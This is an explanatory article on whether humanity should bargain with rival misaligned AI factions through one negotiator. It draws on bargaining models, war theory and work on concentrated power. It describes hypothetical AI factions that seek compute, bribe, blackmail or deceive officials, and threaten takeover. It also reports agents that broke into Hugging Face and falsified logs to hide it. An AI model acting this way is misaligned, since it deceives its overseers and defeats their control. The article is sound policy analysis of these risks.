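# Would a single negotiator for humanity, dealing with rival AI factions, concentrate dangerous power?

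## What a single negotiator for humanity would be

A single negotiator for humanity is a hypothetical institution with the power to bargain with artificial intelligence (AI) systems on behalf of all humans. The idea assumes that several advanced AI systems have goals of their own, compete with one another and look for people willing to help them. If every government and company negotiated alone, the AI systems could choose whichever partner demanded the least in return. A single institution might get better terms. But it would also give AI systems a single office to bribe or deceive, and its own officers might use their power against the people they represent. Writers have written far more about related questions, such as world government or a single international project to build advanced AI, and most of the arguments relevant to a negotiator come from those debates.

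### The scenario

Suppose a company discovers that several thousand copies of its best model have been working together toward a goal nobody gave them. This group is Faction A. Faction B descends from another company's model and runs on rented servers in several countries. Their long-run aims conflict, and each stands to gain if someone shuts the other down. For now, both want computing power (chips and the electricity to run them) and political protection (a state's promise not to delete them or hand them back to their developers).

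Faction A approaches the government of a country with cheap electricity and weak cyber defences, and offers to guard its networks. It also offers a cloud company valuable software in return for server time. Faction B approaches a neighbouring government that has long feared the first one, and offers a drug company designs for new medicines. All four have reasons to accept. Each government suspects that the other will say yes, and having no AI ally may look worse than having a dangerous one. If the factions later use their new resources against people elsewhere, much of the harm will fall on countries that had no part in the bargain.

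Both factions in this story consist of misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. An AI faction is one or more AI systems that act together for shared goals and compete with other AI systems. It could be hard to tell which systems belong to a faction. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that an agreement with one chat session of today's chatbots might not bind other copies of the same model. Similarly, humanity could not rely much on a promise from Faction A if half its copies did not consider themselves parties to it.

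Leverage is the ability to withhold something from the other side or to harm it. The government with cheap electricity has leverage because it can refuse to supply power. Faction A has some too, since it could attack the networks it is offering to guard. Leverage is greatest when a party controls a chokepoint, an input that the AI needs and cannot get from anyone else. One country's electricity is not a chokepoint if its neighbours will also sell power to the AI.

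A party's fallback, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point, is what it gets if bargaining fails. If Faction A can already run 1,000 copies of itself on servers it has stolen or rented, it has little reason to give up those servers for a legal home with room for 800, but an offer of room for 1,500 might interest it. The humans' fallback could be a shutdown that cuts off internet service for a week, or a fight they would probably lose. They would have reason to accept much worse terms in the second case.

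A side deal is an agreement that an AI faction and a human group make outside humanity's common position. The four bargains above become side deals only once humans have a common position.

Capture happens when an institution comes to serve an outside party, or its own officers, instead of those it represents. Faction B might pay the neighbouring government's negotiators or feed them false intelligence about Faction A. Even without bribes, it might make itself so useful to one ministry that the ministry starts to defend it in cabinet. The officials involved may sincerely believe they are serving their country.

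### Three grades of unity

"Humanity bargains as one" could describe arrangements that vary widely in strength. The three most important differ in who can commit humanity to a deal and who can punish people for making separate deals.

The weakest arrangement is a common rule. Every government and firm follows the same policy, for example that nobody supplies computing power or legal protection to an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, and that everyone reports any approach. Faction A tries the first government, then the cloud company, then a third country, and gets the same refusal each time. The arrangement lasts only as long as the participants keep to it, and a secret breach may go unnoticed for months. A rule is also poorly suited to accepting offers, because someone must write the acceptable terms before anyone knows what the factions will offer. This arrangement concentrates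 little power. Whoever drafts the rule has influence, but no office speaks for everyone, so a faction could not commit all the participants by bribing one official.

A ratified negotiator goes further. Governments appoint one delegation and give it a mandate, the written limits on what it may offer or accept. Both factions have to deal with the same people, who can compare the two offers and use each against the other. Any deal the delegation reaches becomes binding only if a separate body ratifies (approves) it. That body might be an assembly of states, a set of national parliaments or voters in a referendum. A captured delegation could still do harm, because the people voting on a deal would depend heavily on what the delegation told them about the factions and the alternatives, but they could refuse the deal. The delegation has no power of its own to punish a government that makes a side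 deal.

The strongest grade is a full-powers negotiator, which can sign deals that bind at once and enforce exclusivity, a rule that only the single negotiator may make deals with AI factions. To enforce that rule, it would need powers such as cutting off a country's supply of chips, freezing a company's accounts, or sending inspectors or soldiers into a data centre. If the neighbouring government took Faction B's offer, this negotiator could stop it. A faction that captured the negotiator would gain both the power to sign for all of humanity and the means to suppress the humans who objected. Even if no AI faction corrupted them, the negotiator's officers could use the same means against opponents who had never spoken to an AI system. Lock-in, an arrangement of power becoming practically impossible to reverse, is also a more obvious worry at this grade than at any other.

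An arrangement could mix these grades, such as a negotiator that needs ratification and leaves punishment to member states. But the danger differs so much between grades that an argument against a full-powers negotiator may not apply to a common rule, and the success of a common rule may be little evidence in favor of a full-powers negotiator. The following sections therefore specify which grade they discuss.

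### International AI institutions in late 2026

No institution of any of these grades existed in late 2026, and nobody had publicly reported an AI faction trying to bargain with humanity. AI systems had, however, acted together against outsiders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that in July nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. The article mentions no offer or demand to anyone. Some researchers propose trading with misaligned models, but mostly as a deal between one developer and its own system.

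Governments and companies were instead discussing how to oversee the people who build AI. Three developments from the autumn of 2026 come closest to a common human position.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' wording. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council's text uses "AI Dialogue" throughout. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording". The texts agree on substance. The two governments will exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and will set up a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents.

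The Greek trade outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not settle which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. He added that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. A White House task force had begun work on reporting procedures for breaches, hacks and rogue models, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

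In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a slightly wider agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that after the two leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said both agreed humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

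The arrangement therefore falls short of even a common rule on dealing with AI systems. Each government has promised to talk and to send alerts, but neither has accepted a limit on whom it may deal with. The triggers that Triolo and other experts described to VOA are accidents and attacks. A quiet offer from an AI system to a ministry would be neither, and a government that found the offer attractive would have good reason not to report it on the line.

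A larger group of countries has raised the idea of an international institution. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September, carried the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders ask companies for independent evaluation and mandatory pre-deployment testing of frontier models, the most capable ones. They ask governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. By 30 October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, according to a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). LaForge and Orr want blocs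 of middle powers to press the idea further.

That summary's phrase "the creation of an international AI agency" is stronger than the original wording. The call is not binding, establishes no agency and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

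American opposition is the largest obstacle to any such body. At the UN that same week, Trump rejected international schemes to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*), and VOA quotes him as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", partly because he thought heavy regulation would make tyranny more likely (Transformer, *The UN can take on AI without Trump*). The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a "global dialogue" on AI governance, but neither can enforce anything.

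The remaining proposal comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* (2026) summarises a 19 October report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Altman had described three possible outcomes to his staff. In one, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, sets safety standards, carries out inspections and monitors the development of advanced systems. In another, the leading laboratories pool their work in a joint organisation like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. In the third, a single company's self-improving AI gives it enough power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", that is, to deprive its rivals of the processors that AI runs on. Altman called the third outcome terrible and seemed to favour the IAEA model.

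These remarks come second-hand from people familiar with an internal conversation, but Altman has said much the same on the record. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that he told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, and that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin". The fullest list of powers comes from a 2023 blog post, quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, in which Altman and two colleagues proposed an authority over every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed them.

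In all of these plans, the party under supervision is a company or a state. None authorises anyone to offer an AI system anything or says who would approve such an offer. A body of government inspectors also has no obvious claim to speak for humanity. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), comes closer by proposing a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both governments and AI laboratories. The assembly would set the pace of AI development, but it would not negotiate with AI systems either.

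Oversight and negotiation could still overlap in practice. An authority with the powers on the 2023 list would control much of what Factions A and B want, because it would decide where and how widely advanced systems may run. Its officials would have leverage over an AI faction, and would be worth capturing, even without a mandate to bargain.

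## The view that humanity needs to bargain as one

Suppose Faction A needs somewhere to run, and twenty governments could each offer it a data centre. The first government asks for a large share of what the AI will produce there. The second prefers a smaller share to none, so it asks for less, and the third undercuts them both. When the bidding stops, the winner gets little more than it would have had with no deal. If the twenty had negotiated only through one delegation, Faction A might have had to give up a share closer to what the data centre was worth to it.

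Another argument for bargaining as one is that some promises can only be made by a party that can bind everyone. For example, an AI faction may want an assurance that nobody will delete it. One government can promise not to, but it cannot promise the same for other governments or for the company that built the model.

Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied both problems in trade unions, lawsuits and wars. A few writers have applied theories from this research to AI, but not to a negotiator for all of humanity.

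### When groups gain by joining together

Whether groups do better by bargaining together depends on whether they can replace one another. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, modelled a firm with two groups of workers who choose how to organise before bargaining. They form one union if they are substitutes and two if they are complements. If either group can do the other's work, the firm keeps running unless both strike. But an airline needs both pilots and mechanics. Either group can ground the planes alone, so two separate unions can make two strike threats, while a merged union can make only one.

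The bargaining case for one negotiator is strong among sellers of substitutes, such as twenty governments offering data-centre space, but weak between sellers of complements, which are different things that an AI system needs together. A maker of advanced chips and a supplier of electricity, for example, sell complements.

An opponent can also divide a group whose members share the cost of resisting. Spier and Che (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, analysed a defendant who makes separate take-it-or-leave-it offers to several plaintiffs. Because a trial has fixed costs, the plaintiffs settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and the problem gets worse with more plaintiffs.

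A made-up case shows how this can happen. Ten plaintiffs have claims worth 100 each, and a trial would cost them 300 in total, leaving them 700 to share. The defendant offers the first plaintiff slightly more than 70, the most she could net from a trial, so she accepts regardless of what the others do. The second plaintiff can predict this. He knows that at most nine people will now share the 300, so he accepts about 67. The offers keep falling until seven have settled. The last three could win 300 at a cost of 300, so the defendant can offer them next to nothing. In total, the ten settle for about 371, instead of the 700 they would have kept after a joint trial.

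Countries that threatened an AI faction with a shutdown would also share a large fixed cost. Each country that accepted a separate offer would leave the others with more to pay, so the faction would only have to buy off enough countries to make the shutdown too expensive for the rest.

The targets may also fail to see in time that they have a common problem. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, argue that when an aggressor attacks one target, bystanders have to guess whether it has a quarrel with that target alone or is starting a wider campaign. If they think a private quarrel is more likely, they stay out, and the victim surrenders. For example, a government that heard that Faction A had seized a neighbour's power grid might reasonably suppose that the neighbour had provoked the attack, and stay out.

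### The most an uncaring AI would concede

The closest thing to a formal treatment of the problem is a November 2026 preprint, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026). It examines the hope that people will stay well off because AI needs them, even if AI does not care about them. The model assumes that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, whether or not they have minds.

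Humans get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI keeps 1 − x. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises steeply at first and then levels off, so the first small share matters most. Before AI, humans had all the resources with s = 1, which gave them a payoff of about 0.632. Mohseni uses this payoff as the baseline for judging whether people end up better or worse off.

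The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at θ = 1 it does not need people. To keep receiving human help, it must leave humans at least a threshold share, enough to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on.

If the two sides agree on a share above that threshold, the AI produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, or output per unit of resources. If bargaining fails and the conflict costs the AI nothing, it takes everything but works less productively, and produces κθ. An AI that cares only about its own output will therefore accept a deal only if

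κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ.

An AI that could do 70% as well without human help as with it will not give up more than 30% of the resources to get that help. The limit depends only on how much the AI relies on people, so a more capable AI would concede just as much as a weaker one that relied on them equally.

Humans can raise this limit if they can do damage. If the AI would lose a fraction γ of its potential output when a negotiation fails, the limit becomes 1 − θ + γ. But as the AI becomes more capable, a fixed amount of damage is a smaller fraction of what it can produce, so γ falls unless people's ability to do damage grows as fast as the AI's potential output.

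The humans' fallback is (1 − δ) times the pre-AI baseline, where δ is the fraction of their old payoff that they would lose if bargaining failed. They could lose it in a war, or because an AI outbid them for land, energy and materials. Any deal has to lie between the fallback and the AI's limit, and where it lies depends on bargaining power, which in this model includes patience, speed and the ability to commit. If an AI had nearly all the bargaining power, even united humans would get only their fallback, or the threshold share if that is worth more.

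Competition among AI systems could help humans. Mohseni considers two or more AIs that want to partner with the human population, when humans can work with only one. Each AI raises its bid until winning is no better than losing, which happens at exactly 1 − θ. Factions A and B might therefore offer humans the best terms available. Copies of one model might not compete at all, because they could bargain as one party.

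The result reverses when one AI faces many human groups. Suppose several identical groups can supply an input and the AI buys from the cheapest. Like the twenty governments, they undercut one another until the winner gets only its fallback, however badly the AI needs the input. If the groups have different fallbacks, the winner gets no more than the second-lowest of them, so the two most desperate governments would in effect set the price for everyone.

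The AI's need for people therefore gives leverage only to whoever controls a chokepoint, not to suppliers who can undercut one another. Mohseni gives one example of such control, a coalition of suppliers that jointly controls the input, which is the closest the paper comes to a single negotiator.

The paper has no result for rival AIs facing divided humans, which is the situation Factions A and B would create. Ordinary market reasoning suggests that the scarcer side would do better. Two factions choosing among twenty data centres could get one cheaply, while twenty factions competing for the output of two chip plants would have to pay a lot. If a single seller represented all twenty data centres, the humans would become the scarcer side.

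### Why unity would pay only for a period

To show the value of unity, this example applies the formulas from Mohseni's model to illustrative numbers, though Mohseni does not use this exact case. Let the human payoff be 1 − e^(−5x), where x is the human share of resources and the 5 means that AI has made resources five times as productive for humans. Humans would then need a fifth of all resources to match their pre-AI payoff of 0.632. If bargaining failed, they would lose 30% of that payoff, leaving a fallback of 0.442. The threshold share for keeping human inputs going is 0.05, and the AI loses nothing from conflict.

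| AI's independence (θ) | Largest share the AI would concede | Best payoff for a united humanity | Payoff for groups that undercut each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.982 | 0.442 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.918 | 0.442 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.632 | 0.442 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.528 | 0.442 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.442 (no deal) | 0.442 |

At θ = 0.5, a united humanity could get up to about 0.918, far more than it had before AI, but groups that undercut each other get 0.442, far less than they had.

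Humans would get the maximum of 0.918 if rival AI factions bid against each other, or if humans held all the bargaining power. With a single AI and equal bargaining power, the model's formula gives humans a share of about 0.27 and a payoff of about 0.74. If the AI had 85% of the bargaining power, the human payoff would be about 0.57, which is worse than life before AI but still better than what divided groups would get.

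At θ = 0.9, the AI would concede at most a tenth of the resources. That would give humans a payoff of 0.393, less than the 0.442 they would get without a deal, so they have no reason to accept and unity adds nothing. In this example, the benefit of unity disappears when θ reaches about 0.88. Once θ passes 0.8, even the best bargain no longer restores the pre-AI payoff.

Unity therefore benefits humans only for a period, which could be short. Mohseni illustrates the transition with one path along which the AI gains independence and bargaining power together. Humans drop below the pre-AI baseline when the AI's independence is only about 0.34, although an acceptable share that would keep them above it exists until about 0.67. The paper does not claim to forecast when either point will arrive, and it assumes that independence rises with capability. If people keep finding new tasks that AI needs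 them for, the period might not end.

A credible threat could lengthen it. If humans could destroy a fifth of the AI's potential output, the limit at θ = 0.9 would rise from 0.1 to 0.3, and the best payoff to about 0.78. The need to make the threat credible is another argument for unity, because a shutdown does little damage if the AI can move to a country that has not joined.

The example may also understate the harm of division, because it keeps every group's fallback fixed while the others make their deals. In reality, a government that gave Faction A more computing power could leave everyone else worse off if their own talks failed. Faction A could then offer them even less the following year.

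An AI that cared about people might leave them more than this model's limit. An AI that had no use for humans' resources might leave people as well off as before, even without a deal. The argument for bargaining as one is strongest when the AI does not care about humans, wants what they have and still needs their help.

### Promises in both directions

A good deal is worth little if the other side doesn't keep it. Goldstein analyzes this problem in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* using the bargaining model of war. Wars destroy things that both sides want, so some peaceful division should suit both better than fighting. If each side has an even chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, fighting is worth 0.4 of the original value to each, so both would do better with any split that gave each side more than that. Bargaining can still fail if they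 disagree about who would win or don't trust each other to respect the split.

Trust is especially difficult when one side is getting stronger. An AI that accepts half of everything today might be able to demand nine-tenths in two years. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack while they can still win, and an AI that expects the attack has a reason to strike first. Some bargains would also change the balance of power. If humans let an AI improve itself, it can use its added strength to demand new terms. An AI that accepts an off-switch gives up the power it would need to defend the agreement.

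Mohseni models a less violent form of the same problem. Humans can stop the move to more independent AI after a first period, and they do so if they expect bad terms later. Sometimes stopping is wasteful, because both sides would have gained by continuing under a firm guarantee. In one computed example with an uncaring AI, humans stopped wastefully in 65% of the later situations considered, and a credible promise from the AI would have prevented this every time. Mohseni recommends building devices that bind AI to future terms early, while humans can still refuse to go on, because devices built later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

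Both papers treat humanity as a single side, so neither considers whether humans could keep their own promises. Their reasoning suggests this would be hard if humans were divided. If one country threatens to stop development unless it gets a guarantee, the AI can ignore the threat as long as development continues elsewhere. One government's promise to keep the AI safe also means little while other governments can still delete it. A negotiator who could commit every government could offer and threaten more.

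Unity would not make the AI's promises more reliable, however. Faction A could agree to generous terms with all of humanity and break them once it no longer needed anyone. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. This would ease the problem, but developers everywhere would have to observe the limit, which is a reason to have at least a common rule. Goldstein also considers only AI systems with roughly human-level power, since an AI that could win easily would have little reason to bargain.

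Limiting the fighting may also be difficult. Opponents who want to avoid total war need focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect. In human wars, these have often been borders, coastlines and the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein argues that they work partly because each side has something similar to lose. An AI faction might have no cities, civilians or territory, in which case humans could not offer to spare its cities if it spared theirs.

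One remedy Goldstein discusses is to publish a list that matches each human city with a cluster of AI computers, so that each side knows what it would lose by attacking. Another is to give AI systems a physical territory, perhaps in Antarctica. A single negotiator could announce one list and one border, while twenty governments might each announce their own. But Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems strong national identities, to make it harder for them to unite against humans. A government with its own loyal AI systems might be less willing to let anyone else negotiate for it.

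### Whether people would unite

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, built an earlier model of why people threatened by AI might fail to join forces. They wrote it when image generators had begun to take work from digital artists. In the model, the threatened people face an "AI replacement movement" of companies and people who want unrestricted automation. The movement doesn't include AI systems with goals of their own, so the model is only indirectly relevant to Factions A and B.

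The model represents the conflict as a line of battles. The human side has m parts and the other side has n, and each side's strength is divided equally among its parts. The winner of each battle moves the front one step forward, and the war ends when one side has lost all its ground. If the other side is s times as strong overall, the human side wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + sm/n).

If the opponent is four times as strong but split into ten parts, the formula gives a completely united human side a 60% chance of winning the war. That falls to 39% if the human side is split into two parts, and to less than 8% if it is split into three. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against any sufficiently strong opponent. Against a weak one, it can be a mistake. If the opponent has half the humans' strength, complete unity gives a 95% chance of victory and two parts give 99%,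 because a side with only one part cannot survive a single defeat.

Members must then decide whether to unite. Each has a veto, and each would have to give something up now for better odds of a benefit later. In the model, members refuse if they care little about the future (myopia), underestimate the harm they face (naivety), or expect to gain from the other side's victory (collaborationism). They also refuse if they expect certain defeat (defeatism) or certain victory (complacency), since unity then seems to change nothing. The veto would be a serious obstacle to a negotiator for all humans, because one government that liked Faction B's offer could prevent the others from forming a common front.

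The historical evidence for these predictions is thin. Park and Tegmark describe three military campaigns and two American industry campaigns that drew attention away from packaging and plastic production and towards litter and recycling. They also collect remarks by AI-industry leaders that could encourage the five attitudes. Park and Tegmark call this support preliminary. They did not measure any of the model's parameters in the historical cases or compare those cases with ones in which a divided side won.

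One of their own examples poorly supports the argument for a single authority. In the First Balkan War of 1912–13, the Ottoman Empire, under one government, split its field armies and lost to a league of four separate states. The defeat is evidence for concentrating troops, but hardly for giving a political community one decision-maker.

How strong the common institution would have to be also depends on the obstacles to unity. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) uses two standard games to classify ways of dividing opponents. In a Stag Hunt, everyone does best if all cooperate, but cooperating alone is dangerous. A government in that position would refuse Faction A if it trusted the others to refuse, so a common rule with reliable reporting might be enough. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, each player gains by cheating whatever the others do, but cooperation can survive if the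 players meet repeatedly and can punish cheating later.

The worked example looks more like a Prisoners' Dilemma. If humanity held out for terms worth 0.918, a government with a fallback of 0.442 could gain a great deal by secretly accepting 0.8. If that government's help made Faction A unbeatable, there would be no later round in which to punish the government. Someone might then need the power to block the side deal in advance, and the objections to a full-powers negotiator start with that power.

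### Who controls the coalition

Mohseni's result about chokepoints requires only that nobody can undercut the supplier. A coalition of every government could meet that condition, but so could one company or a dozen officials. In a computed example, an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about people at all, the elite stays above the pre-AI baseline until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. At an independence of only 0.5, everyone else stays above that baseline only if the AI's care for people is at least 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

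Much of that gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the rest of the population has less bargaining power than the elite and would lose much more from conflict. If they matched the elite on both, they would need no care from the AI at that level of independence. But people who can replace one another and control nothing that the AI needs would plausibly have less bargaining power.

A single negotiator could end up in the same position as that elite. The model treats a coalition as one actor, so the 0.918 in the worked example is the payoff to humans as a bloc. How much of it reaches people who hold no office in the coalition would depend on the officials who control the chokepoint. Mohseni calls this "the alignment question, asked of people", and leaves it open. Goldstein sets aside competition among special interests within each side, and Park and Tegmark's united movement has no leaders.

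This omission matters most when unity is most valuable. At θ = 0.5, Faction A would concede up to half of all resources to humanity. It would much rather give a twentieth to the negotiator's officers personally and a fifth to everyone else, and the officers might prefer that too. The model can't represent this offer because it treats the officers and the people they represent as one player.

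## The view that a single negotiator would be the greater danger

Authority to talk to AI factions gives an institution little power over people unless it must also stop everyone else from talking to them, which gives it a great deal. People who fear a single negotiator can accept that unity would win better terms from Factions A and B and still object to the power needed to enforce it.

### What it would take to stop side deals

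If Faction A wants a single data centre, it has to win over only one of the twenty governments, and the more they jointly demand, the more a defector can gain. If the negotiator demands half of what Faction A will produce there, to share equally among the governments, each would get 2.5%. Faction A can secretly offer one of them a third. That government then gets about thirteen times its share of the common deal, and the faction gives up a third instead of a half. If the negotiator had asked for only a tenth, Faction A would have had much less reason to make a secret offer. A negotiator that drives a harder bargain with AI therefore has to police humans more heavily to prevent side deals.

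To deter side deals, a single negotiator would have to either punish governments very harshly or watch them very closely. Suppose a side deal is worth 100 to a government, which keeps the proceeds even if inspectors find out. If inspectors discover one side deal in four, only a penalty above 400 will deter the government. If the negotiator can't impose a penalty of more than 150, inspectors have to discover more than two deals in three.

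Side deals would be difficult to detect. Faction B may want something easier to hide than a large data centre, such as a favourable vote, a forged permit or a technician who ignores an alarm. It can offer deals over any internet connection to millions of people at once. Inspectors would often be looking for conversations, which are harder to find than the factories and missiles that weapons inspectors look for.

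Punishment raises a different problem. A fine may deter a drug company, but a nuclear-armed state that has just gained an AI ally can refuse to pay. To be sure of stopping that state, the negotiator would need more force than the strongest likely defector and its AI ally combined. Faction A might gladly supply that force against people who deal with Faction B. Any faction that has already won over the negotiator benefits from the negotiator's exclusive right to make deals, because it makes helping the faction's rivals a crime.

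Someone also has to decide what counts as a deal with a faction. A company might buy accounting software without knowing that the model behind it belongs to Faction B. An opposition party might publish its own terms for a settlement, and Faction B might then praise them. Both the company and the party could be innocent. But a negotiator allowed to investigate them on secret evidence, on the grounds that disclosure would help the factions, could ruin people who had never knowingly dealt with an AI system.

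The strength of this argument depends on how many kinds of dealings with the factions must be reserved for the negotiator. If the factions lack only advanced chips, and a few plants make all of them, guarding those plants might be enough, and everyone else could talk to the factions freely. The argument is much stronger if ordinary people and small firms can give the factions something useful.

A common rule would also need policing, since each government would have to watch its own citizens. But someone wrongly accused by one government could still flee to another country or publish the evidence there. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a ratified negotiator without enforcement powers, but such a negotiator couldn't stop the side deals that could ruin its position.

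### Graft, rule and control by an AI

The officers of a full-powers negotiator could go wrong in three ways, which call for different safeguards.

The negotiator's officers might accept worse terms for humanity in return for private payments. Most people would be worse off, but the officers would not particularly want to govern them. Auditors could look for unexplained wealth, and honest successors could try to reopen the terms.

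The officers negotiating for humanity could bargain honestly, win an excellent deal and still use their enforcement powers to stay in office. They might postpone an election because the talks had reached a delicate stage, then charge the leading opponent with making a side deal. A good bargain could even make their position safer by giving them more to hand out to supporters. Philip Pettit and other republican political philosophers would object even if the officers never did any of this, because they hold that people are unfree when someone can interfere in their lives at will, however kindly that person behaves.

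In the third case, an AI faction controls the officers. It could use threats or blackmail, or write the intelligence reports they rely on. Replacing the officers would not help much if their successors read the same reports. A human dictator at least wants a planet humans can live on, while a misaligned AI faction might not.

One of these dangers can lead to another. An officer who takes a bribe gives the faction that paid it material for blackmail. Officers who plan to rule may want an AI that can outwit their opponents, and could end up depending on whoever provides it.

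Safeguards can also work against each other. Secrecy keeps the factions from learning the lowest offer the negotiator would accept, but it also hides bribes from auditors. Short terms of office make it harder to build a dictatorship, but they leave inexperienced people negotiating with systems that may be very persuasive. A powerful AI adviser loyal to the officers might protect them from deception, but it might also help them act without public consent.

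### What would disappear with the rivals

The closest published analysis is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who call it a rough research note. It considers a plan to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, but does not discuss bargaining with AI.

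Hadshar and Davidson describe how merging AI projects into one would concentrate power. The single project would have more resources than any project it replaced, and fewer people would have both the technical skill to spot abuse and a reason to expose it. Rival companies have a motive to examine each other's systems and to show customers that their own AI serves the public instead of its developers. A project without rivals would lose that motive.

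The rest of the world would probably have less access to advanced AI as well. Competing companies gain by selling better products sooner and more cheaply, but a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself. Hadshar and Davidson also expect one project to grow closer to the US government than several would, partly because the president's attention is limited. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government, which might have checked each other, would become less independent.

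Together, these changes would make a coup easier. A small group could keep the most advanced systems to itself. It could also more easily give them secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve particular people, because fewer outside experts could detect those loyalties.

A well-designed project could counter some of this. It might let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or accept legal limits on lobbying and on buying media companies. But Hadshar and Davidson think such safeguards would be less robust than having several projects, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A monopoly that ignores its own rules may lose nothing, since its customers have no rival to turn to. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would reliably stop it once it was powerful.

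They find it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it is probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if, for example, governments fail to regulate a race between Western companies, several projects prove impossible to protect from theft, or China speeds up less than they expect in response to a merger.

Much of the reasoning about rivals also applies to a negotiator, and the part about outside checks applies more strongly. Outside engineers could still examine a monopoly's products, but if only the negotiator may speak to Faction A, nobody else can check its account of what Faction A offered. Internal checks matter here too, because a ratifying assembly protects people only while the negotiator has to wait for its vote, and a negotiator with its own inspectors and soldiers might stop waiting.

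The argument about access to AI is less relevant, because a negotiator need not build or sell any AI, and companies could keep competing under it. The effects of a race with China also disappear if China is a member. But a negotiator for all humans would lack the powerful foreign rival that a Western project would still have.

Competition would also work differently than in Hadshar and Davidson's analysis, where rivals compete partly by offering the public safer or cheaper AI. Governments competing to host Faction A would instead offer better terms to the faction. Rivals could therefore undercut an honest negotiator, even though they could also expose corruption.

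Finally, the two cases rest on different estimates of the danger from misaligned AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from it below 10%, and acknowledge that a large enough risk of AI takeover could outweigh their worries about concentrated power. A negotiator would be needed only if powerful misaligned AI already existed, and someone who accepts all their reasoning about rivals could still prefer one negotiator in that situation.

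They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. If the same is true of bargaining, whether a negotiator's deals need ratification could matter more than whether there is one negotiator or several.

### A government with no outside

Older arguments against a single world authority also concern what is lost when no independent power remains. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred separate states, even with the risk of war, to a universal monarchy in which one power had absorbed the others. He thought that laws lose force as the territory they govern grows, and that the resulting despotism would destroy the sources of good in its subjects before collapsing into anarchy. He proposed a voluntary league of free states instead.

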